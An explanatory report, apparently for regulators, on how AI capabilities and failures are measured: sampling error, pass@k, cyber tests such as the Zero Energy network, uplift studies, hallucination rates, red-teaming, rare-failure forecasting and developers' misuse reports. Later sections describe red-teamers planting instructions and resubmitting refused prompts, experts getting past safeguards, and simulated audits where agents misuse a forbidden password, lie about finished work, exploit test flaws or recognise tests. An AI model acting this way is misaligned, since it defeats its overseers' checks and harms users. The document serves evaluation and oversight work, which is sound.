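A test uses only a sample of the tasks that testers could have written. Another sample would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error measures how different. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, then

standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

If a model passes 60% of 200 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. Statisticians usually use a range of about two standard errors either side of the result, which here is roughly 53% to 67%. Halving the width of that range would take four times as many tasks.

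Luck affects the results of small samples far more. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, which is also 60%, but the same formula gives a range of about 30% to 90%.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, and often they aren't. OpenAI's SRE-Bench asks models to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. It has 262 tasks, but the designers made them from only 19 programs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, solved 68.7% of the tasks with four attempts at each. If the tasks were independent, the range would be 63% to 74%. If the model always solved either all the tasks from a program or none of them, the test would in effect contain 19 tasks, and the range would be 48% to 90%. The right range is probably wider than the first and narrower than the second.

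None of these ranges accounts for weak elicitation, a faulty grader or a badly chosen proxy, so a very precise score can still be a poor measure of what a model can do.

### Why the number of attempts matters

A model that usually fails may still succeed if it can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

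| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 65% | over 99% |
| 25% | 25% | 68% | 94% | over 99% |

Two developers could report success rates of 10% and 65% for equally capable models if the first figure is for one attempt at each task and the second counts a success in any of ten attempts. A regulator that doesn't know this may wrongly conclude that the second model is more capable and restrict it, or worry about it more than the first. System cards often use the labels pass@1 and pass@4 for one attempt and four.

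In tests by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of 10 long attack scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The 9 in 10 matters more to an attacker who can easily retry. A hospital that relies on a model to check drug doses needs to know how often the first answer is right, since nobody there will ask ten times and pick the best reply.

Real attempts are rarely independent, though. A model that lacks essential knowledge will fail every time, so the formula can overstate the risk. Failed attempts on a real network may also alert its defenders. The safest course is for testers to run the attempts and publish how many they made, how many succeeded and what each attempt cost.

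Repeating tests is getting expensive. *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that the firm's own benchmark costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes per task for that model at maximum effort. At that price, running 200 tasks once would cost about $5,300, and running each ten times would cost about $53,000.

### Comparing the result with a threshold

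Developers' own thresholds work like the risk tiers in the EU Code. If a model reaches a threshold, its developer promises to respond, for example by adding safeguards or delaying the release. OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity is Critical. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

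No single score settles whether a model meets these conditions. Somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how much protection counts as "well protected". The AI Security Institute aims to decide in advance which test results would put a model over each threshold. Otherwise, a developer can decide what the results mean after seeing them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this complaint about Anthropic's biology tests, where the scores rose again in November and Anthropic again judged that the model had not reached its next threshold. He agrees with the decision but wants to know what score would have changed it.

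Even an exact pass mark would leave doubtful cases. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 41 real bugs from its own research, which had taken its researchers hours or days to fix. The model scored 32 out of 41 (78.05%), and OpenAI judged that this fell short of its High level for AI self-improvement. With so few bugs, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 91%. If the pass mark were 85%, the test would be too small to establish whether the model was above or below it. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI rated the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

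Developers sometimes respond to this doubt by assuming the worst. After seeing early results for its next generation of models, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did much the same for biology in 2025, adding safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This is sensible for a company that might be wrong, but a regulator should read such a rating as a precaution, since a model can get it either by doing very well on the tests or because the tests were inconclusive.

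### What each kind of test shows and costs

Testers have four main methods, and the more realistic ones take longer.

| Method | What it shows | Main weakness | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | Knowledge and skill across many short tasks | Unlike real use | Days to run; cheap per task, though less so for the newest models |
| Long agent task | Whether a model can link many steps without help | Few environments, often without defenders | Months to build, then hours per run |
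| Expert probing | How a model copes with open-ended work, and where it goes wrong | Depends on the expert; usually one try per scenario | One to several weeks of specialists' time |
| Uplift study | Whether people do better with the model than without it | Small samples, and results that may arrive after the next model | Several weeks or more, plus recruitment |

In expert probing, a specialist may ask for help with each step of a particular crime, or give the model a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets. This can reveal problems that no one thought to put in a benchmark.

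The AI Security Institute described a way to limit the use of expensive methods by testing in stages. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. A worrying result leads to manual work, which takes another week or two, and then perhaps to full expert probing or an uplift study. This saves a great deal of effort, but if the automated tests miss a danger, nobody runs the later ones. The institute called it an open question how far results from one stage can stand in for results from the next.

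Release schedules also make the slower methods harder to use. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI supplied updated versions during those 18 days and released the model on 17 November. SecureBio had less time than the 30 days in the US executive order, which left little time for an uplift study.

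### Uplift studies in practice

An uplift study, like a drug trial, needs a control group, whose members do the same task with only the usual tools, such as internet search.

A set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 2*, gives the results of a virology trial of this kind. On a scale from 0 to 1, the control group averaged 0.27, while the best group, which used Mythos Preview as an agent, averaged 0.68, about two and a half times as much. But participants with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, against 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. If a single critical error would ruin the work, most of the assisted participants were still some way from success.

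Samples in this field are small because each participant requires many hours. Yu and colleagues' 40 security testers, for example, formed only 20 pairs. If the person with the agent had done better in 14 of 20 such pairs, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 90%, and the result could still be due to chance.

Beginners are only part of the concern, so Anthropic also runs exercises with experts. Mowshowitz quotes its results for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026. Teams worked on a scenario about either bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, or rare earths. There were 16 participants per scenario, and graders scored the teams' reports.

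The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other scenario. Yet no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

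The estimates of time saved are the weakest part of this evidence. They are opinions about what would have happened without the model, and people who have just spent hours with a helpful tool may not be good judges of that. Comparing them with a second set of teams working without the model would give a better estimate, but would double the number of experts needed. The feasibility scores are more persuasive, because graders can judge feasibility from the report alone. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would give advance warning of a model that overcomes the remaining failures.

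### A government test: Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute began its testing programme in November 2023. By the time it published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had tested more than 30 leading models but had mostly shared the results inside government and with AI companies. The full *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of trends in frontier AI. The Institute has since also published individual tests, the most striking of them on 1 December 2026.

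Most simulated networks contain a way in that the designers put there on purpose, so a model that finds it has solved a problem with a known answer. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. This network has no deliberate way in, and its design went through a security review. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building it and expected it to withstand attack for some time.

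In the AI Security Institute's first test of the new models on its Zero Energy network, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had completed the institute's earlier, weakly defended network until April, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. At that price an attacker could afford to fail many times. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the design, responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

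A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all 12 attempts, so twelve successes out of twelve don't establish that the model always succeeds. The standard-error formula gives an error of zero for this result, but it is unreliable when the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. More importantly, all 12 attempts were on one network, Zero Energy. They are good evidence that the model can break into that network, but much weaker evidence about how many other well-built networks it could enter.

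The conditions also favoured the attacker, because OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9 adds that a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A regulator would want the test repeated with that mistake fixed. It would also want to know why any attempts by GPT-6 Astra did not finish, since leaving out failed runs would make a model look more capable than it is. Still, the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to explain away, because that model faced the same network without its safeguards and made no progress.

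### A system card: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The evidence for that rating came from automated tests, expert-supervised attacks on real software, and external tests by Irregular.

The expert-supervised tests come closest to OpenAI's definition of Critical. Staff gave the model the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system, web access and up to 64 helper agents, and asked it to find unknown flaws and break in. They monitored it for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours the model had a working attack on the browser, but the experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. They asked the model to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The model broke the operating system's protections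 within 12 hours.

Irregular's results are more mixed. On 226 challenges in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%, with an uncertainty range of 32% to 44%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%, with a range of 10% to 20%). The ranges are far apart, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. In a smaller test by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. GPT-6 Astra again did clearly better, but its true success rate on such targets could be anywhere from about 25% to 66%.

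However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its defences in place, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's own success against an official browser release. The two teams may have meant different things by "hardened". Their test conditions also differed. Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet, while OpenAI's model could search the web and work for more than a day with dozens of helpers.

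OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" well-protected systems, and its experts describe success against two. The rating therefore rests partly on judgement, and OpenAI chose the more cautious one. A regulator who wanted stronger evidence could ask Irregular to repeat its hardest challenges with OpenAI's set-up and the same amount of computing. If the model still failed, the two sets of results probably differ because the targets do. If it succeeded, Irregular's first test had failed to elicit an ability the model has.

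## How are failures and unwanted tendencies found?

GPT-6 Astra can break into a browser, but that result doesn't show how often the model invents a fact, helps someone it should refuse, or breaks a rule without being asked to. Testers look for these failures mainly by asking factual questions, attacking the model with hostile prompts, measuring how well its safeguards separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and placing it in simulated situations to see what it does. All four methods tend to miss very rare failures, so researchers have started to forecast those.

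### Factual errors

A language model can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact, which researchers call hallucination. Testers measure it by asking questions with known answers and recording whether the model answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of this kind. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields. Its best-known result is the hallucination rate, the share of questions a model could not answer correctly on which it guessed. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula:

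hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

The formula excludes correct answers, so the rate describes only what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November at its maximum effort setting, although only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly.

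The table applies the rates to 100 questions. Some of its figures are calculated from the firm's net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model and effort setting | Correct | Not correct | Wrong answers among these | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 52 | 2 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 42 | 5 | 11% |
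| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65 | 35 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79 | 21 | 12 | 57% |

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon knows more than Argon. But Carbon guesses more often when it doesn't know, so its rate of wrong answers on questions it cannot answer is almost three times as high. Fable 5.2 has a higher rate than Opus 5.5 (57% against 50%) but gives fewer wrong answers overall (12 against 17), because there are fewer questions it cannot answer. A hospital choosing between those two would probably care more about the number of wrong answers than about the rate.

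A model can also get a low rate by declining nearly everything. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. The rate also depends on settings, and Carbon's 4% is for medium effort.

Artificial Analysis compared scores on its public and private questions across 86 models and found an average difference of only 0.2 points, so models do not seem to have gained much from seeing the public questions in training. Comparisons over time need more care. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The following month the firm removed easy questions and added new ones, so those figures are not comparable with the ones in the table.

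### Red-teaming

A red team tries to make a model fail. Its members disguise harmful requests, plant misleading instructions in documents that an agent will read, and record what works. Another language model can do much of the search for failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote prompts asking for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It could produce 100,000 prompts from a single instruction.

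One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and the developer can then try to repair it. An attack's success rate is harder to interpret. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety and concluded that success depends on the kind of attacker the testers assume, the number of attempts, the defences in place and who judges the answers. A judge who counts every answer except a refusal as a success will report a higher rate than one who counts only answers a criminal could use.

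Red-team prompts are also poor at predicting everyday failures. OpenAI keeps a set of "challenging prompts", taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested whether scores on this set predicted which kinds of failure would become more or less common after a new model's release. Among failures whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the scores predicted the direction of change correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance. One likely reason is that a new model may fail in situations that the set doesn't cover.

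### Safeguards and their two kinds of error

A safeguard can let a harmful request through (wrongful compliance) or block a legitimate one (wrongful refusal). Developers can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other, so a regulator needs to know the rates of both. China's standard is unusual in limiting both rates.

Even a small rate of wrongful refusal affects many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so roughly 99% of the blocked requests would be legitimate. Some of those might come from a hospital's own security staff.

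Testers have to decide what counts as a refusal. When a security researcher's request to Fable is blocked, it usually goes to an older model, which gives a weaker answer. A test that counts only refusals would record no error.

Testers also have to decide how many times to try each prompt. Jones and colleagues found that prompts a model nearly always refuses sometimes produce useful instructions when testers submit them repeatedly. A rate based on one try per prompt therefore overstates how well a safeguard works against someone who keeps trying.

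The effort a skilled attacker needs to get past a model's safeguards can be more informative than how often attacks succeed. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 40 times as long to get past the later model's safeguards against biological misuse, although they eventually found a way past every system they tested. A regulator can use such a figure to judge which attackers a safeguard would probably stop, but the figure goes out of date as soon as someone publishes a faster attack.

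### Simulated situations

Some unwanted behaviour occurs without a harmful request. An agent might lie about having finished a job, or use a password without permission. To look for this, auditors invent a situation in which the model could misbehave and see whether it does.

In a typical audit, the model acts as an agent for an imaginary company. A second model plays the staff and makes up the results of any tools the agent uses. The agent has a task and a deadline, and it comes across an administrator's password as it works. Auditors run the scene many times, and a judge, often a third model, marks the runs in which the agent used the password. They can change one detail, such as whether the agent has reason to think someone is watching, and run the scene again. The AI Security Institute used a related method to measure cheating in its cybersecurity tests.

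Anthropic's Petri generates such conversations automatically to test for serious misbehaviour, including deception, undermining human oversight and attempts by a model to preserve itself. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) compared published Petri scores with results from a simpler test. They gave 15 models 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag any answer it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had Petri scores, and both methods ranked the same model as better in 53 of the 55 possible pairs of those models.

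This is surprising, because most WildChat conversations are short and ordinary. Perhaps models that behave well in small matters also behave well in serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll's more cautious explanation is that common faults, such as invented facts or badly judged refusals, account for much of Petri's overall score. They don't know which is right. Until someone finds out, a regulator who wants to know about deception should ask for the deception results separately rather than rely on a model's overall rank.

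Another weakness in the comparison is that the judge was an OpenAI model, grading OpenAI's models alongside those of competitors. Using a different judge changed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs, but that judge was also from OpenAI.

### Why rare failures escape tests

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of requests. The chance that testers see no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean result is the solution of

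(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A model that passes 3,000 trials without a failure could still fail as often as once in every 1,000 requests, which is the 95% upper bound on its failure rate. At a million requests a day, that would be 1,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, testers would need three million trials without a failure.

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. But the calculation holds only if the trials resemble real requests and the grader notices every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Testers also learn much less from 3,000 rewordings of the same question than from 3,000 different questions.

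Large samples help testers find rare failures, but only up to a point. Sheahan and Carroll note that a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations. At a million requests a day, the same failure would happen about 30 times a day. Testers must also know what to look for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures will be discovered only after release, despite extensive testing.

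### Forecasting from a small sample

To get more information from each prompt, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that it will produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. This probability, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability, can be well above zero even if the model refused every time testers tried the prompt.

Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of prompts is likely to contain worse ones. The researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that among the most dangerous prompts

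highest score expected in *n* prompts ≈ *c* + *d* × log *n*

The researchers estimate *c* and *d* from the ten highest scores in a small test and extend the line. With 1,000 prompts, for example, they can see how much riskier the top 0.1% are than the top 1%, and use the difference to predict how risky the worst prompt in 100,000 would be.

They tried this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both without the later assistant training. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the measured risk in 86% of cases. That is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by far more. Across all forecasts of the single most dangerous prompt, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model, which matters because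 an underestimate gives false reassurance.

The forecasts assume that people will send the same mix of prompts after release as testers used before it, and that attackers won't adapt. A real attacker can change tactics after a refusal, so the forecasts are more useful for estimating the effect of more users than the effect of one clever user.

A forecast also doesn't give developers an example of the failure to study. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for producing such examples efficiently. None of the earlier training methods beat simply running the model until the behaviour turns up often enough, then training a copy on the examples. But for a one-in-a-million failure, collecting those first examples could take millions of runs.

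### Replaying real conversations

To test a new model before release, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take a random sample of recent user conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off just after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. Another model then searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and counts the familiar ones. The researchers use these counts to predict how often each familiar kind will occur after release, then check the predictions against the same counts from real conversations.

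The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. When the frequency of a failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 92% of the time for the kinds of failure that the challenging prompts also cover, and 84% of the time for all kinds. Its predicted failure rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

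Replay's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model makes superficial use of its search tool as if it were a calculator. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own real conversations, so that any remaining difference had to come from the test environment. They found that the environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had copied the live product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a test environment, but until they do, the same problem could hide a more dangerous failure.

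Replay was also compared with a simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as the model before it. Replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories and no more accurate overall. It did better where failure rates had changed substantially, coming closer in 8 of 11 categories. Regulators most need to know about those categories, but nobody can tell in advance which they will be.

The researchers left out business accounts (including any held by hospitals), API customers, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Replay also assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one, which is less likely when the new model can do more.

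Failure rates are hardest to predict for agents, because what an agent does next depends on what its tools return. When Sheahan and Carroll used the public WildChat dataset instead of OpenAI's private records, their predictions were within about a factor of three of the real rates on average. For the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains little agent activity, so newer public data might reduce the gap.

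### What a regulator can conclude from a simulation

Suppose an audit finds that an agent uses the forbidden password in 10% of runs. The rate in real use depends on two quantities:

rate in real use = how often the situation arises × how often the model misbehaves when it does

Suppose a model misuses one in ten of the passwords it comes across. If agents come across a password in one session in 100, the model would misuse one in about one session in 1,000. If they come across one in every 100,000 sessions, it would do so in about one session in a million. The audit estimates only how often the model misuses a password once it has come across one, and only in the scenes that the auditors wrote. Ulurmak and Kurban make a similar point about striking cases in which models exploited flaws in their tests. They treat these cases as examples under particular conditions, not as estimates of how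 common the behaviour is.

A regulator can still conclude a good deal from the 10%. That version of the model, with those tools and instructions, sometimes uses a password it has been told not to use. If another version does so in 2% of runs of the same scenes, with enough runs to rule out chance, the other version is safer in those scenes. The regulator could reasonably ask the developer to keep passwords out of the agent's reach, or to repeat the audit with different wording. Where the possible harm is severe, even one well-documented run may justify such a request.

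The result doesn't establish why the model broke the rule. It may have misread an instruction, treated the scene as fiction, or put finishing the task ahead of the rule. Auditors can test some of these explanations by stating the rule more clearly or removing the deadline. The cause matters because a fix that works for one may not work for another.

An audit that finds no misuse supports a weaker conclusion than one that does. If 300 runs show no misuse, the rate could still be as high as 1% in the scenes tested, and the audit puts no limit on the rate in other scenes. The model might also have behaved well because it recognised the test. To estimate the number of incidents from either result, the regulator would need to know how often real agents face such situations, which is recorded in the developer's usage data.

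## What do records of use and misuse show, and who holds them?

The developer that runs a model holds nearly all the records of how people use it. Outsiders mostly see what the developer decides to publish, which is usually statistics about ordinary use and reports on a few abusive customers. Authorities in the US and Australia have begun to demand more information.

### What a developer can see

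When someone uses a chatbot on the developer's own site, the developer can record every prompt and reply, any uploaded files, and account details such as an email address and payment method. These records can reveal a lot about what users are doing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Within hours of a test firing that seems to have failed, the group asked Claude to work out why.

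Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, but it could not establish from its logs that the group had failed. Logs can also be incomplete, because some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the developer doesn't keep the content of their conversations. Anthropic found that a platform for life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude had used a service covered by such an agreement to hide their requests.

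Logs can contain data from people who never meant to use the model. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling them. One of DeepSeek's customers exposed working login details for a Russian government database this way.

Traffic like this can distort usage statistics too. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 from accounts it attributes to Alibaba. It accuses Alibaba of copying Claude's abilities to train its own models. Much of that traffic involved software engineering, so if analysts included it, they would overestimate how much ordinary customers use Claude for coding.

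### Turning conversations into statistics

Developers can't have staff read millions of conversations, and most users would object if they did. One solution is a classifier, a model that sorts conversations into categories chosen in advance, such as medical questions or requests for malware. Staff can then review the conversations it flags. But a classifier won't identify a kind of use that nobody thought to define as a category.

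Clustering can reveal uses that nobody expected. *Clio* (2024) presents Anthropic's early system for this, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to attack it, sets out the main steps:

1. A language model writes a short description of what each user asked for, leaving out personal details.
2. An algorithm groups similar descriptions, and the system drops groups that contain few conversations, for example fewer than 50.
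3. A model summarises each remaining group.
4. Another model grades each summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

These steps reduce the risk of exposing someone but don't guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA* shows that an attacker who adds specially written conversations to the data can make the system leak information from another user's conversation. A minimum group size of 50 conversations offers little protection if the attacker wrote 49 of them.

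*Urania* (2025) introduced a method with a mathematical guarantee, known as differential privacy. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that for any possible output,

probability with a given conversation included ≤ *e*^*ε* × probability without it

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. A smaller *ε* (epsilon) means stronger privacy. If *ε* is 0.1, including your conversation can change the probability of any published result by a factor of about 1.1 at most.

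Systems usually do this by adding random noise. With one common kind of noise and an *ε* of 0.1, a published count would be off by about 10 on average. That hardly matters for a count of 50,000 conversations about recipes, but it would swamp a count of four conversations about growing a pathogen. The method therefore works worst for the rare uses that most worry regulators.

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that Urania's formal guarantee covers only single conversations, and that protecting all of a user's conversations together remains future work. For someone who had 30 conversations about the same illness, the factor of 1.1 could grow to about 20. Developers can fix this by limiting how much each user contributes to the statistics.

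*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) uses Urania to analyse the text prompts, but not the images, from Nano Banana, Google's commercial image generator. The system groups the prompts, answers multiple-choice questions about each conversation, and releases only privacy-protected totals. In earlier tests, evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to those made without privacy protection, so the protection need not make broad findings less useful.

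Most published usage reports give broad findings. *Clio* lists the most common uses of Claude's free and Pro versions and compares how speakers of different languages use them. OpenAI's September 2025 study of ChatGPT found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. A health regulator could use such reports to estimate how often people ask medical questions, but not how often the answers were dangerous.

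### How developers find and report misuse

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Investigators review an account's activity, try to work out who is behind it, and ban the accounts involved.

A single blocked request can expose a much larger operation. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering the chikungunya virus in ways that might help it spread and evade immunity. Because the work was to take place at a military research institute, investigators looked further and found a platform that had been hiding its users' requests. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later began sending biology prompts to other companies' more permissive models.

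Other abuse is hard to spot because each request looks harmless. One customer sought equipment for Russian government and defence buyers through ordinary price enquiries and supplier searches. The Yemeni group split its work across many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole plan. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team writing software for a drone swarm, and eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

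Anthropic publishes the methods and targets in such cases, and sometimes web addresses that other companies can block. For its biology cases, it withholds the names of institutions, countries, biological agents and techniques, and doesn't assert that the scientists intended harm.

Politicians can drop that caution when they cite this kind of evidence. In California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom cites "apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons". He doesn't identify the cases, but if he meant Anthropic's, he claimed more than the company did.

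### Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports compared

Anthropic's September report covers many kinds of abuse, while OpenAI has recently published shorter reports on one or two operations at a time. In June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts that probably came from China. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) followed in August, and a report on a Russian and an Iranian operation came out in October.

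The August case shows what investigators can learn by combining logs with public information. OpenAI found Russian ChatGPT accounts being used to write social media posts for a supposed research institute in Israel. It then checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. Readers can check the copying, but not the link to the ChatGPT accounts, because only OpenAI can see those accounts.

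*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) summarises the October report. The Iranian operation used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in roughly a dozen publications. OpenAI didn't name the publications, so their readers can't tell whether they saw the articles.

| | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, August and October 2026 |
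|---|---|---|
| Cases | Seven areas, including hacking, fraud, biology and weapons | Three influence operations |
| Method | Mainly conversations, account data and technical traces | Conversations, then the posts and websites they led to |
| Figures given | Accounts, victims or exchanges in some cases | Articles, fake identities and followers |
| Withheld | Institutions, countries and agents in biology cases | Number of accounts in the August case; publications in the October one |
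| Missing denominators | Accounts searched, total users, share of abuse detected | The same |

Without those denominators, nobody can turn the cases into rates. Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so we can't infer from the three of its six weapons cases that were in China that half of all such misuse happens there.

Anthropic came closer to a systematic count when it searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it regards as adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. To interpret that number, a regulator would need to know how many accounts Anthropic searched and how many of the efforts were worrying.

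In another analysis, Anthropic summarised the activity of each of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how well they coordinate AI tools rather than by their technical skill. This is better evidence about patterns than a few striking cases, but it leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch.

Enforcement totals are larger but harder to interpret. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025, February figures), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025, August figures) and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). The company doesn't give its total number of users alongside these figures or break the bans down by reason, so a rise could reflect more abuse, more users or a purge of fake accounts.

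Reports of misuse can also rise because detection improves. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to the US clearing house for child-abuse material in the first half of 2025, and 5,005 in the second half. The company describes matching uploads against known images in its account of the first period, and also mentions classifiers in its account of the second. Some of the eightfold rise may therefore come from the classifiers.

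### How many people is 0.15%?

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculates that this amounts to 1.2 million people a week.

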